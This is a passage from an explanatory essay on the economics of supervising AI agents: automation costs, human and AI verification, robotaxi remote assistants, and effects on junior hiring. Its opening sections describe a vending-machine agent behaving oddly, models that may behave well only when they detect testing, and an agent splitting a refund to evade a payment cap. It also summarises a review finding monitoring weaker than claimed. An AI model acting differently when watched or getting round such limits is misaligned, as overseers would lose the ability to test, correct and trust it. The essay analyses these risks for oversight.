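The eye-screening system does the same thing to every photograph, but an AI agent chooses among many actions and responds to what people tell it, so a new setting can bring out behaviour that never appeared in tests. For example, the vending-machine agent improved in Anthropic's offices and then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. During the first experiment, it also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when someone told it that it was a computer program. A checklist of shopkeeping errors would not have included this behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act also overlooks this problem, because it tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after it goes into use.

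A more serious difficulty is that a system might behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. Even a million successful tests would then reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the limitations of its safety argument. The report assesses the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Part of the argument is that earlier Anthropic models have shown no severe, widespread misalignment. This is a track record, but it covers several versions of the software rather than a single system. The report also acknowledges that some forms of misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that models' abilities might change suddenly as the models grow.

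Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

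Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. Because Anthropic had this control, a critical verdict is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

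If a system is safe only because it lacks an ability, that safety ends with the first model that has it. Time horizons are doubling every few months, so a company that relies on this argument has to make it again for each new model and can't rely on the old model's clean record. For ordinary work, an employer can get more durable safety by limiting what the agent is permitted to do. If the airline's payment system rejects any refund above $200, the limit applies however capable the agent is. The airline still has to anticipate ways around the limit, since an agent could pay a $4,000 refund in 20 parts. Capping the total paid to each customer would prevent this, even if no one had seen the agent try it.

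## Will supervision disappear, or is it the cheapest lasting arrangement?

An airline that has good evidence about its refund agent still has to decide how much human work to pay for, and economists disagree about where such decisions lead. Li and colleagues expect many firms to keep people on part of a task indefinitely, because the last gains in accuracy cost more than the labour they save. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes a later economy in which computers do all the work that growth depends on, including any checking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every kind of valuable work.)

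### The rising cost of the last few per cent

In Li and colleagues' model, a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to build. For the part of a task that AI could do, the firm pays

(1 − r) × cost of doing the work by hand + cost of the AI system

where r is the share of human time the system saves. Full automation means r = 1, and partial automation is anything between 0 and 1. A more accurate system saves more time, but accuracy comes from more data, longer training and larger models, and each of these helps less the more of it a firm already has. The firm should stop when the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves.

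Suppose an airline spends $1 million a year on staff who handle refunds, and could buy agents of increasing quality:

| Share of work the agent does | Agent's yearly cost | Remaining staff cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 90% | $280,000 | $100,000 | $380,000 |
| 95% | $400,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
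| 100% | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |

Raising automation from 80% to 90% costs $80,000 and saves $100,000. The next five percentage points would cost $120,000 and save only $50,000, so the airline stops at 90%, even though full automation would still be cheaper than having no agent.

Li and colleagues trained image-recognition models with different amounts of data and computation to estimate real costs. On a task with two possible answers, such as whether a product is defective, a small system saved 80% of human time, and a system with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation saved 91%. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase raised the saving from 35% to 75%.

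They calculated these percentages by assuming that human work is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve, and did not time anyone. The assumption is based on experiments in which people took longer to choose when more options were likely. By this measure, a system that narrows 500 equally likely animal species down to five has done about 74% of the work. That figure may be too high, since the last five species are probably the hardest to tell apart.

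Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. In 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people who knew these occupations, asked how often workers make mistakes, and used the answers to set the accuracy a system would need. If each firm had to develop its own systems, it would be worth automating only 10.8% of the work that vision AI could do, measured by pay (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing.

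The main obstacle is the fixed cost. Li and colleagues put the engineering for one system at about $3.5 million over five years. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article on earlier work by the same research group, describes a bakery whose five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year. At Li and colleagues' estimate, a system would have to serve more than 50 such bakeries to cover the engineering alone.

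### One system shared by many firms

Much more work is worth automating when firms share a system. If one system served every firm in the same narrowly defined industry, 96.7% of the pay would be worth automating. If one served the whole American economy, the figure would be 99.6%, nearly all of it through full automation (95.8%). In the airline example, the step from 95% to 100% costs $400,000 and saves one airline $50,000, but it would save nine airlines $450,000 between them.

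These results cast some doubt on Li and colleagues' conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. They call the economy-wide figure an upper bound and note that shared systems for particular industries were generally not yet available. But companies already buy access to shared language models, and an airline that rents a refund agent splits the development cost with the vendor's other customers. Partial automation seems more likely to last in complex work that few people do. In the model, AI takes over about 24% of airport security screeners' time, almost all through full automation. It takes over only 6% of zoologists' time, all through partial automation, because identifying animals involves more than 250 categories.

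Lasting partial automation would not mean lasting supervision either. In this model, people finish what the AI leaves undone, as in deferral, but nobody checks the AI's work. If the airline also had staff review every reply the agent handles, and each review took a quarter of the time the job takes by hand, its lowest possible total cost would rise from $380,000 to about $600,000. An airline that keeps people for the hard cases would still have a strong reason to stop reviewing the ones the AI handles.

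### Work that is cheap to do and expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues start from this cost of checking. They compare what it costs AI to do each task with what it costs a person to verify the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and data grow. The cost to verify is

wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ the checker's experience

Mistakes can take anywhere from milliseconds, for a programming error, to years, for a bad investment, to show up. More experienced checkers work faster but can cost more overall. If someone with four times the experience takes a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much per hour, the check costs twice as much.

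"Agent measurability" is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage. "Human measurability" is the share whose results people can check within the budget for checking. The "measurability gap" is agent measurability minus human measurability. Suppose an airline has 100 kinds of task:

| | People can afford to check | Too expensive to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper for AI to do | 40 | 40 |
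| Cheaper for a person to do | 10 | 10 |

Agent measurability is 80%, human measurability is 50%, and the gap is 30 points. But the airline could hand AI 40 kinds of task that it can't afford to check. The gap understates the problem because it gives credit for the ten tasks that people can check but AI doesn't do, and Catalini and colleagues accept that the 40 are what create the risk. If computing becomes so cheap that AI does all 100, the number of unchecked kinds rises to 50, although people are no worse at checking than before. (Catalini and colleagues expect people to get worse too, as AI takes over the junior work that trains future checkers.)

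If someone else bears most of the loss from errors, a firm may use work it cannot afford to check. The health insurer in the earlier example skips a $5 check because a wrongful denial mostly hurts the patient. Air Canada had to pay one misled customer, Jake Moffatt, $650.88. A $5 check breaks even if errors cost the firm $312.50 each on average. It would therefore pay for itself only if about half of all misled customers won as much as Moffatt did, but most would never file a claim.

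Competition makes this worse, because a company that skips the checks can charge less, and buyers can't easily tell its work from a careful rival's. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make the company pay for the harm it causes. They expect some AI companies to eventually sell guaranteed results, because a company that has to pay for every bad refund has a reason to find out how many there are.

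Catalini and colleagues present a theory and do not measure either share of tasks. Two of their assumptions also make the problem look worse than it may be. First, their formula includes wages for the whole time until the outcome is known, on the grounds that someone remains responsible until then. But a reviewer can check other work while waiting, and the firm bears the risk of a late-discovered error whether or not anyone reviewed the work. Second, their model counts AI work as productive only if people can afford to verify it. Yet most unchecked refunds are still correct, and Waymo's passengers reach their destinations without anyone watching the car.

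### Computers that also do the checking

Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work at some finite cost, and that computing power will keep growing. He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy needs more and more of it to keep growing, such as producing energy and delivering goods. The rest is "supplementary" work, which he suggests may include the arts, hospitality and customer support. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may still do some supplementary work entirely by themselves, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

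Once that happens, a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Suppose the whole workforce does jobs that would take 100 units of computing power, each unit produces one unit of output, and computers can do every job:

| Computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
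| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stop growing while output rises fifty-fold, and nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo still shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were, workers could leave, set up an economy without AGI and earn what they used to. This argument fails if the workers would also need something scarce, such as land, that buyers in the AGI economy can outbid them for. It also applies only to total wages, so one group's pay can drop suddenly when computers become able to do the last task that only that group could do.

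The model leaves almost no room for supervision, because Restrepo assumes that AI systems need no human "input, guidance, or effort". Checking is either unnecessary or one more job for computers. If people had to check every output, checking would be a bottleneck that nobody could automate. The economy could then grow only as fast as people could check, much as review time limits how far AI can speed up a single expert, and good checkers would become very well paid. Restrepo and Catalini and colleagues therefore reach opposite conclusions about the value of human work largely because they disagree about whether machines can do the checking. (Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. His results describe an eventual outcome and carry no date.)

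### Can AI check AI?

Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion because a checker built like the agent may share its blind spots and approve its mistakes, which gives the firm false confidence. Their model includes a large penalty for this, but they assume its size rather than estimate it from data.

Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and an AI checker catches 90% of the errors outside the blind spots it shares with the agent.

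| Errors in a shared blind spot | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 2 |
| Half | 9 | 11 |
| All | 0 | 20 |

If a firm believes it is in the top row but is really in the middle one, more than five times as many errors escape as it thinks. Even so, the middle row is slightly better than the human reviewer in the earlier example who caught 40% of errors, let 12 through and took 25 hours.

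Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people and software can share blind spots. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's. The experiment does not establish how common shared blind spots are, because Anthropic planted the commands and so could not measure how often the check misses mistakes that the agent itself would make.

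Cheap AI checks, even flawed ones, reduce the amount of human review worth paying for. Without an AI checker, a $5 human review pays for itself if an error costs more than $312.50. If an AI checker goes first and shares half the agent's blind spots, that threshold rises to about $570. If it shares none, the threshold rises to $3,125. Both figures assume that the human reviewer catches 80% of the errors the AI checker missed. The actual share would probably be lower, which would raise both thresholds further.

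A firm can reduce shared errors by using a different model as the checker or, better, by giving the checker evidence that the agent cannot distort. A customer may talk the refund agent into a $900 payment, but a program that looks up the fare in the booking database will still find that the ticket cost $300. The firm also needs people to audit some of the outputs the AI checker approved, because otherwise it cannot tell which row of the table applies to it.

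Catalini and colleagues' model counts any check a machine can do, such as the fare lookup, as ordinary machine work rather than human verification. The claim that human verification will be the bottleneck is therefore partly true by definition. The important question is how much checking remains that machines cannot do.

### Cheaper human checks

Better tools can also make each hour of human checking more effective. Catalini and colleagues suggest detailed records of what an agent did, continuous monitoring, and simulations in which people practise spotting failures. In some fields, checking is already much easier than doing the work. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, so nobody needs to know how the AI found it.

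If people check every output and an agent's workload grows tenfold, each check has to become ten times faster to avoid hiring more staff. A random audit needs 3,000 cases without an error to support an error rate below 0.1%. At three minutes each, these take 150 hours to check, whether the agent handles 10,000 cases a month or 10 million. With random audits, the amount of human checking therefore depends less on how much work AI does than on how many kinds of work it does and how often the software changes, since each new kind or version needs its own sample.

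But an audit does not stop individual mistakes. An error rate of 0.1% means 10,000 errors in 10 million cases. That may be acceptable for $40 refunds, but not for cancer diagnoses. The bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe is therefore most plausible where a single error does great harm and few experts can recognise it.

### What falling prices do to partial automation

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing falls by only about a fifth each year.

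For the airline, going from 95% to 100% automation costs $400,000 and saves $50,000. If the whole cost fell 13-fold in a year, the step would cost about $31,000, and full automation would become the cheapest choice. But if only computing costs fell, and they made up a tenth of the total, the step would still cost $363,000, and the airline would stay at 90%. Brookings makes the more general point that data and staff costs become the bottleneck if they fall more slowly than computing costs.

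Those other costs are probably falling too. A firm can now adapt a general-purpose model with written instructions instead of thousands of labelled examples, and AI agents can write much of the software that connects the model to the firm's records. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. If Li and colleagues' full $3.5 million engineering cost fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $1,600 after three years. Brookings found that some tasks would not be worth automating even at $1,000 a system, but these involve low wages or very little work.

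Cheaper computing does not lower the cost of the human time needed to prove that a system is reliable. The airline would still have to spend $2.4 million on checks to justify ending review of cases in which an error costs $1 million. Li and colleagues' rising cost curve may therefore still apply in a different form, because a nearly perfect system may become cheap to build while the evidence that it is nearly perfect stays expensive. For rare and very costly errors, keeping a supervisor may cost less than proving that the system doesn't need one.

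### Supervision that people keep by choice

Some supervision does not depend on error rates at all, because people want to make certain decisions themselves.

Leaders of AI companies argued in November 2026 about whether humans should stay in charge of AI. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and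 distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The companies are competitors, so each has a reason to present itself as the one that keeps people in charge.

Amodei's distinction is useful regardless of what his company's employees think. A passenger in a driverless taxi gives up the steering but still chooses the destination. To tell which kind of supervision a job has, one can ask whether people would still want the supervisor if the AI were proven to make fewer mistakes. An airline would probably let its refund reviewers go, but many citizens would still want a human judge to pass sentence.

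Restrepo doubts that such preferences will stop automation. He argues that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch", and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. His argument is persuasive for medical treatment, where people mainly want the patient to recover, but less so for a prison sentence or a law, where people may care who has the authority to decide as well as whether the decision is good.

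Keeping control of the goals can take little time. A manager might spend ten hours a year on the airline's refund policy, while staff who approve every reply spend 25 hours a month on 1,000 requests. Keeping control of each decision takes longer and may also lead to more mistakes. When people had the final say on which hotel reviews were fake, for example, they did slightly worse than the AI alone. Where AI is better, people who insist on the final say would have to accept such mistakes, or approve whatever the AI recommends and keep control only in name.

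A company that keeps people in charge by choice also has a cost its rivals can avoid. It can recover that cost if customers will pay for human involvement. Catalini and colleagues expect some will, as customers already do for live theatre and handmade goods. But someone an AI system judges, such as a defendant or a benefits claimant, usually can't choose a different provider, so human control over those decisions will probably last only if the law requires it.

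## How does the need for supervisors change jobs in the near term?

As long as AI systems need people to supervise and support them, that work will provide jobs. There may be more or fewer of these jobs than there were under the old way of working, depending on how much human time each piece of work still takes and how much more of it customers buy once it gets cheaper.

### When cheaper work means more jobs

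Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers keep accounts for small businesses. AI cuts the human time per set of accounts to a fraction s of what it was, and the price falls in step. How buyers respond depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1, a 1% price cut leads them to buy about 1% more. With a constant e, they buy s^(−e) times as much as before, and each unit takes s times as much labour, so the demand for labour becomes

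s × s^(−e) = s^(1−e)

times what it was. If AI cuts human time to a third:

| Elasticity e | Accounts kept | Bookkeepers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as many | 577 |
| 1 | 3 times as many | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as many | 1,732 |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records, also notes that higher productivity in an occupation can raise or lower employment in it, depending partly on how elastic demand is. For an airline's refund desk, the elasticity e is close to zero, because passengers don't request more refunds when refunds become cheaper to process. If staff need 1.5 minutes to approve a draft instead of six to handle the request, the airline needs about a quarter as many staff.

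When e is 1, all 1,000 bookkeepers keep their jobs whether human time falls to a third, a tenth or a hundredth. But if it falls to zero, the work employs nobody, however many accounts customers want. The formula hides this, because it lets the price fall to zero and sales grow without limit. In practice the AI costs something too. If it adds 5% of the old price to each set of accounts, labour demand is s × (s + 0.05)^(−e), and the number of bookkeepers is:

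| Human time left | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 538 | 870 | 1,404 |
| 10% | 258 | 667 | 1,721 |
| 5% | 158 | 500 | 1,581 |
| 1% | 41 | 167 | 680 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the number of jobs rises until human time falls to a tenth of its original level, then declines. Removing the last 5%, or three minutes of each original hour, eliminates 1,581 jobs, which is more than existed before AI. Ending the last of the supervision therefore affects employment far more than the earlier savings did. Human time also includes support, so a system that no longer needs anyone to check it can still require many people to answer its questions.

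Removing the safety driver cut the human time Waymo spent on driving and remote help by about 94%. Rides would have to increase about 17-fold for those two jobs to employ as many people as before. Fares can't fall by 94% to attract those extra rides, because the car, its electricity and its cleaning still cost money.

The model leaves out a lot. Companies may keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices, and wages may change. Customers who save money on bookkeeping will spend it on something else, which creates jobs elsewhere. Layoffs take weeks, but sales can take years to grow. The model also doesn't show who gets the remaining jobs, which may need different skills or be in another country.

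### Remote assistants at Pony.ai

For *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong interviewed five remote assistants at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company. One, Sun Jian, was a driving instructor who became a safety driver there in 2021, when a car might need him to take over five or six times a day. He expected cars to need a safety driver for another seven or eight years, but by the end of 2022 Pony.ai had permission to test without one, and he moved to an office.

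Some remote assistants did not start as drivers. Two of Sun's colleagues, Song Yun and Lan Zhi, joined directly as remote assistants in 2022, and another, Yu Fei, had studied art. New recruits need a driving licence and a safe record. They train for about a month, then typically work for about six months with an experienced assistant supervising them one-to-one.

The work has changed as the cars have improved. Song remembers when a robotaxi would stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, whereas now it usually drives around by itself. Motional, an American company, reports a similar change in a letter published with Interiano's. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote assistance in 2022 and account for about 6% now. (These are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of requests fell.)

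Yu now spends much of her day dealing with passengers, reminding them to fasten seat belts or close doors properly. One angry caller was a first-time rider frightened by a normal U-turn in fast traffic. Better driving software would not have prevented that call, so passengers may still need human support after the cars no longer need help driving. Some of this work will still shrink as first-time riders become regulars, and Pony.ai has already reduced some requests from visually impaired passengers by adding features for them.

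The assistants' work also reduces the need for them. Motional can use the routes its staff review as training data, and intends this to make requests for help less frequent. Catalini and colleagues call it the "Codifier's Curse" when experts turn their experience into the data that trains their replacements.

So far, growth in the number of cars has outweighed the fall in remote staff needed per car. Goldman Sachs, as quoted by Wong, expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to roughly six million in 2035. At its forecast staffing ratios, remote staff would increase from about 1,200 to about 230,000, even though each car would need less than a quarter as much help. But even if each of those cars replaced only one driver, 26 driving jobs would disappear for every remote job.

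Three of the five people Wong interviewed are now team leaders, and a fourth trains new staff. Early recruits to a growing team often do well, so their careers may be a poor guide to what later recruits can expect.

### Hours, pay and location

The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe conditions that vary a lot for similar work:

| Company | Typical shift | Background or training |
| --- | --- | --- |
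| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Some are former commercial drivers |
| May Mobility | 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | Prefers a degree in a related field |
| Tesla | 7½ hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Prefers ride-hailing or similar experience |
| Waymo | Nine hours, including overnight shifts | A separate test for each type of request |

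Waymo measures how correctly and how quickly its assistants handle requests. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to live work. Measuring speed is risky if it leads assistants to answer before they understand the scene.

The letters give no wages, though Aurora mentions annual bonuses, shares in the company and benefits. *Humans in the Loop*, an MIT study of how companies use generative AI (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), reports that pay in older supervisory jobs varies widely. People who oversee complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace generally have interesting, well-paid jobs. Operators who watch automated factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those posts.

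Remote assistants, unlike taxi drivers, don't have to be in the same city as the passenger, so their jobs can also move abroad. Half of Waymo's assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, for contractors that Waymo supervises, and they need good English. At the rate estimated earlier, about 17 hours of driving require one hour of an assistant's work, of which only about half an hour is done in the United States.

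The complex tasks that Waymo keeps in the United States include responding to collisions, talking to the police and arranging towing. The other six companies that replied to Markey keep all the assistants for their American vehicles in the United States, so the technology does not require moving the work abroad. Still, Waymo has by far the largest American fleet, and the others may face more pressure to cut costs as they grow.

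### Office staff who become supervisors

The most direct evidence about supervision in offices comes from Armstrong and Shah, whose group interviewed people at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing between 2023 and 2025. Where these companies used generative AI, workers did less of the work themselves and supervised more of it. Some customer service staff, for example, stopped talking to customers and began overseeing a chatbot's conversations with them.

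The companies made no significant AI-related layoffs. One reason may be that workers usually do more than one task. A factory worker who inspects parts often has other tasks on the production line, so a camera that takes over inspection doesn't replace the worker.

Armstrong and Shah found that AI tools had no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Some tools helped beginners do work they could not otherwise have done, while others were useful only to people who already knew the subject. At the drug company BMS, staff assemble drug-approval documents that draw on many fields of expertise. An experienced employee can judge whether an AI draft is right, but a beginner would have to ask human experts. The new jobs also varied in quality. Some people had tedious reading to do, while others interpreted unusual results and solved problems, which took more skill and held their attention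 better.

The companies were mostly large and well established, and such firms change slowly. The interviewees were often managers, who may have a rosier view of a job than the person who does it. Agents were only beginning to appear when the research ended, and they have improved greatly since then. (Google helped fund the study.)

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested how the type of work affects managers' plans. In mid-2026 they surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, asking each to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. About half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as data maintenance. The rest read about complex tasks that need judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations.

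Managers who read about complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also rated human review of AI output as more important, but only by 0.15 points. The effect on review was small partly because managers already rated it 4.32 out of 5 for standardised tasks. However, managers could rate review highly without committing any money to it, and the survey did not measure how many hours of review a firm would pay for.

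Before the experiment, the managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| Expect no effect | 63% | 65% |
| Expect more hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

On average, managers expected to hire fewer experienced people, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire more, partly to oversee AI. The managers value supervision highly but seem to expect their current staff to provide it. They were reporting intentions, and only about one in eight of the firms contacted took part.

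Some writers hope that people who lose their jobs to AI could find work supervising it. *From Automation-Induced Job Loss to a Supervisory Economy?* (2026) tested this idea with data from 12 countries between 2014 and 2023. AI's effect on unemployment was not significantly different in countries with a larger share of senior and middle managers. This is weak evidence, because someone who manages people may never supervise an AI system, and the data end before most companies adopted generative AI. Two of the article's four reviewers also declined to approve it.

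### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

Most employment studies measure "exposure", or how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. They don't record whether anyone supervises the AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about supervision.

The most detailed figures come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in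 July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy. The gap for young people comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, since they have not been leaving or losing exposed jobs at a higher rate. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. In one comparison, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for how many graduates work in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is small enough to be due to chance. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT was released.

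Using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where AI mostly automates tasks from those where it mostly complements the worker. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This would make sense if experienced people were supervising AI that does work juniors used to do, but we can't tell from these categories whether they are. For example, a lawyer who has AI draft a contract and then checks every clause is supervising, but the request for the draft would probably count as automation.

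DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It sees an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, and finds that the first redundancies attributed to AI are mainly in finance and IT. It adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

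France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value of the industry's output has risen. Demand for programming has therefore grown more slowly than output per worker, at least so far. If AI is the reason, cheaper software has not created enough extra work to keep every programmer employed. Most French firms expect the pressure on jobs to continue. Genre and Parpais analysed a survey of some 7,000 firms from early 2026 and found that firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

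Employment in Canada grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI, according to a Statistics Canada analysis summarised in Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, which resembles the American pattern. But it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree. AI alone probably doesn't explain that, because the most exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree.

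### How future supervisors learn the work

A fall in junior hiring matters for supervision because today's supervisors mostly learned by doing junior work. An accountant who can see that an AI system's figures look wrong has usually prepared many sets of accounts by hand. If AI prepares the accounts, the next generation may never acquire that judgment. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and argue that AI reduces the future number of capable checkers just as checking becomes more valuable.

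The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 supervisors, and each spent five years as a junior and will spend 25 as a supervisor. Every year 40 retire and 40 juniors replace them. If employers cut junior recruitment by a fifth, nothing changes for five years, because the juniors already hired are still coming through. After that, the profession loses eight supervisors a year:

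| Years after the cut | Supervisors if recruitment falls by a fifth | Supervisors if recruitment stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 960 | 800 |
| 20 | 880 | 400 |
| 30 | 800 | 0 |

An employer who noticed the problem in year ten would need another five years to train anyone new. Employers also have a reason to leave training to others, since a rival can hire a junior as soon as another employer has paid for the five years of training.

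This is not a problem if the need for supervisors falls as fast as the supply. In the middle column, the need would have to fall by only eight posts a year. The Missing Junior Loop is therefore most serious in professions where AI soon takes over the junior work but people must keep checking it for decades.

The payroll data support the first half of the argument, because employers have hired fewer young people in exposed occupations. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The second half of the argument, a shortage of experts, could hardly have appeared yet, because ChatGPT is only four years old.

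Juniors who do get hired may also learn less. Armstrong and Shah warn that people who use AI may be "doing, but not learning". They cite a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT for a research task remembered less of their work than those who used a search engine or only their memory. One student task is weak evidence about how people learn over a career. Juniors also learn a lot from colleagues, though, and one financial company in Armstrong and Shah's own study worried that teams had begun to collaborate less as they used AI more.

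Catalini and colleagues accept that AI could also speed up training. People could practise on simulated cases, including rare ones that a junior might otherwise not see for years. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about their work, suggests that this could fit years of experience into months. Neither document reports a trial of this prediction.

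Remote assistance for self-driving cars offers some evidence that people can learn to supervise AI without first doing the work themselves. Song and Lan became team leaders at Pony.ai without having worked as safety drivers. Waymo trains its assistants on recordings of real events, and when a May Mobility assistant handles a request badly, the company turns the event into a simulation for later training. But these recruits could already drive, and remote assistance is a much narrower job than law or medicine. Pony.ai's newcomers also spend six months beside an experienced colleague, so even this faster training requires enough experienced people.

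Many experiments have found that AI helps beginners more than experts, but a beginner who does well with AI may be unable to do the work without it. A better test would take the AI away after a year and compare these beginners with others who had trained without it, much as the colonoscopy studies tested experienced doctors.

Employers could instead give juniors harder work from the start. The German managers were more inclined to hire a junior for complex tasks than for standardised ones, so such jobs may survive. But Rost and Stephany also cite research by Westby and colleagues, which found that junior software vacancies declined compared with senior ones after ChatGPT appeared. The remaining junior jobs required more experience, which someone has to provide first.

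The most reliable solution may be to have trainees do some work without AI, even where AI could do it, but the cost varies widely between jobs. If a refund reviewer should first process 1,000 requests unaided, at six minutes each, the airline pays for 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks. If a lawyer should first do 1,000 legal searches, at four hours each, the firm pays for 4,000 hours, or about two years. Clients used to cover much of that cost by paying for junior lawyers' time, but few will pay for four hours of work when an AI system can produce a draft in five minutes.

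Armstrong and Shah recommend that training institutions produce more experts in fields such as medicine and computer science, even if demand for entry-level staff falls for a while. That would shift some of the cost of training away from employers. But courses mainly teach the written knowledge that AI already handles well, so graduates would still need somewhere to practise.
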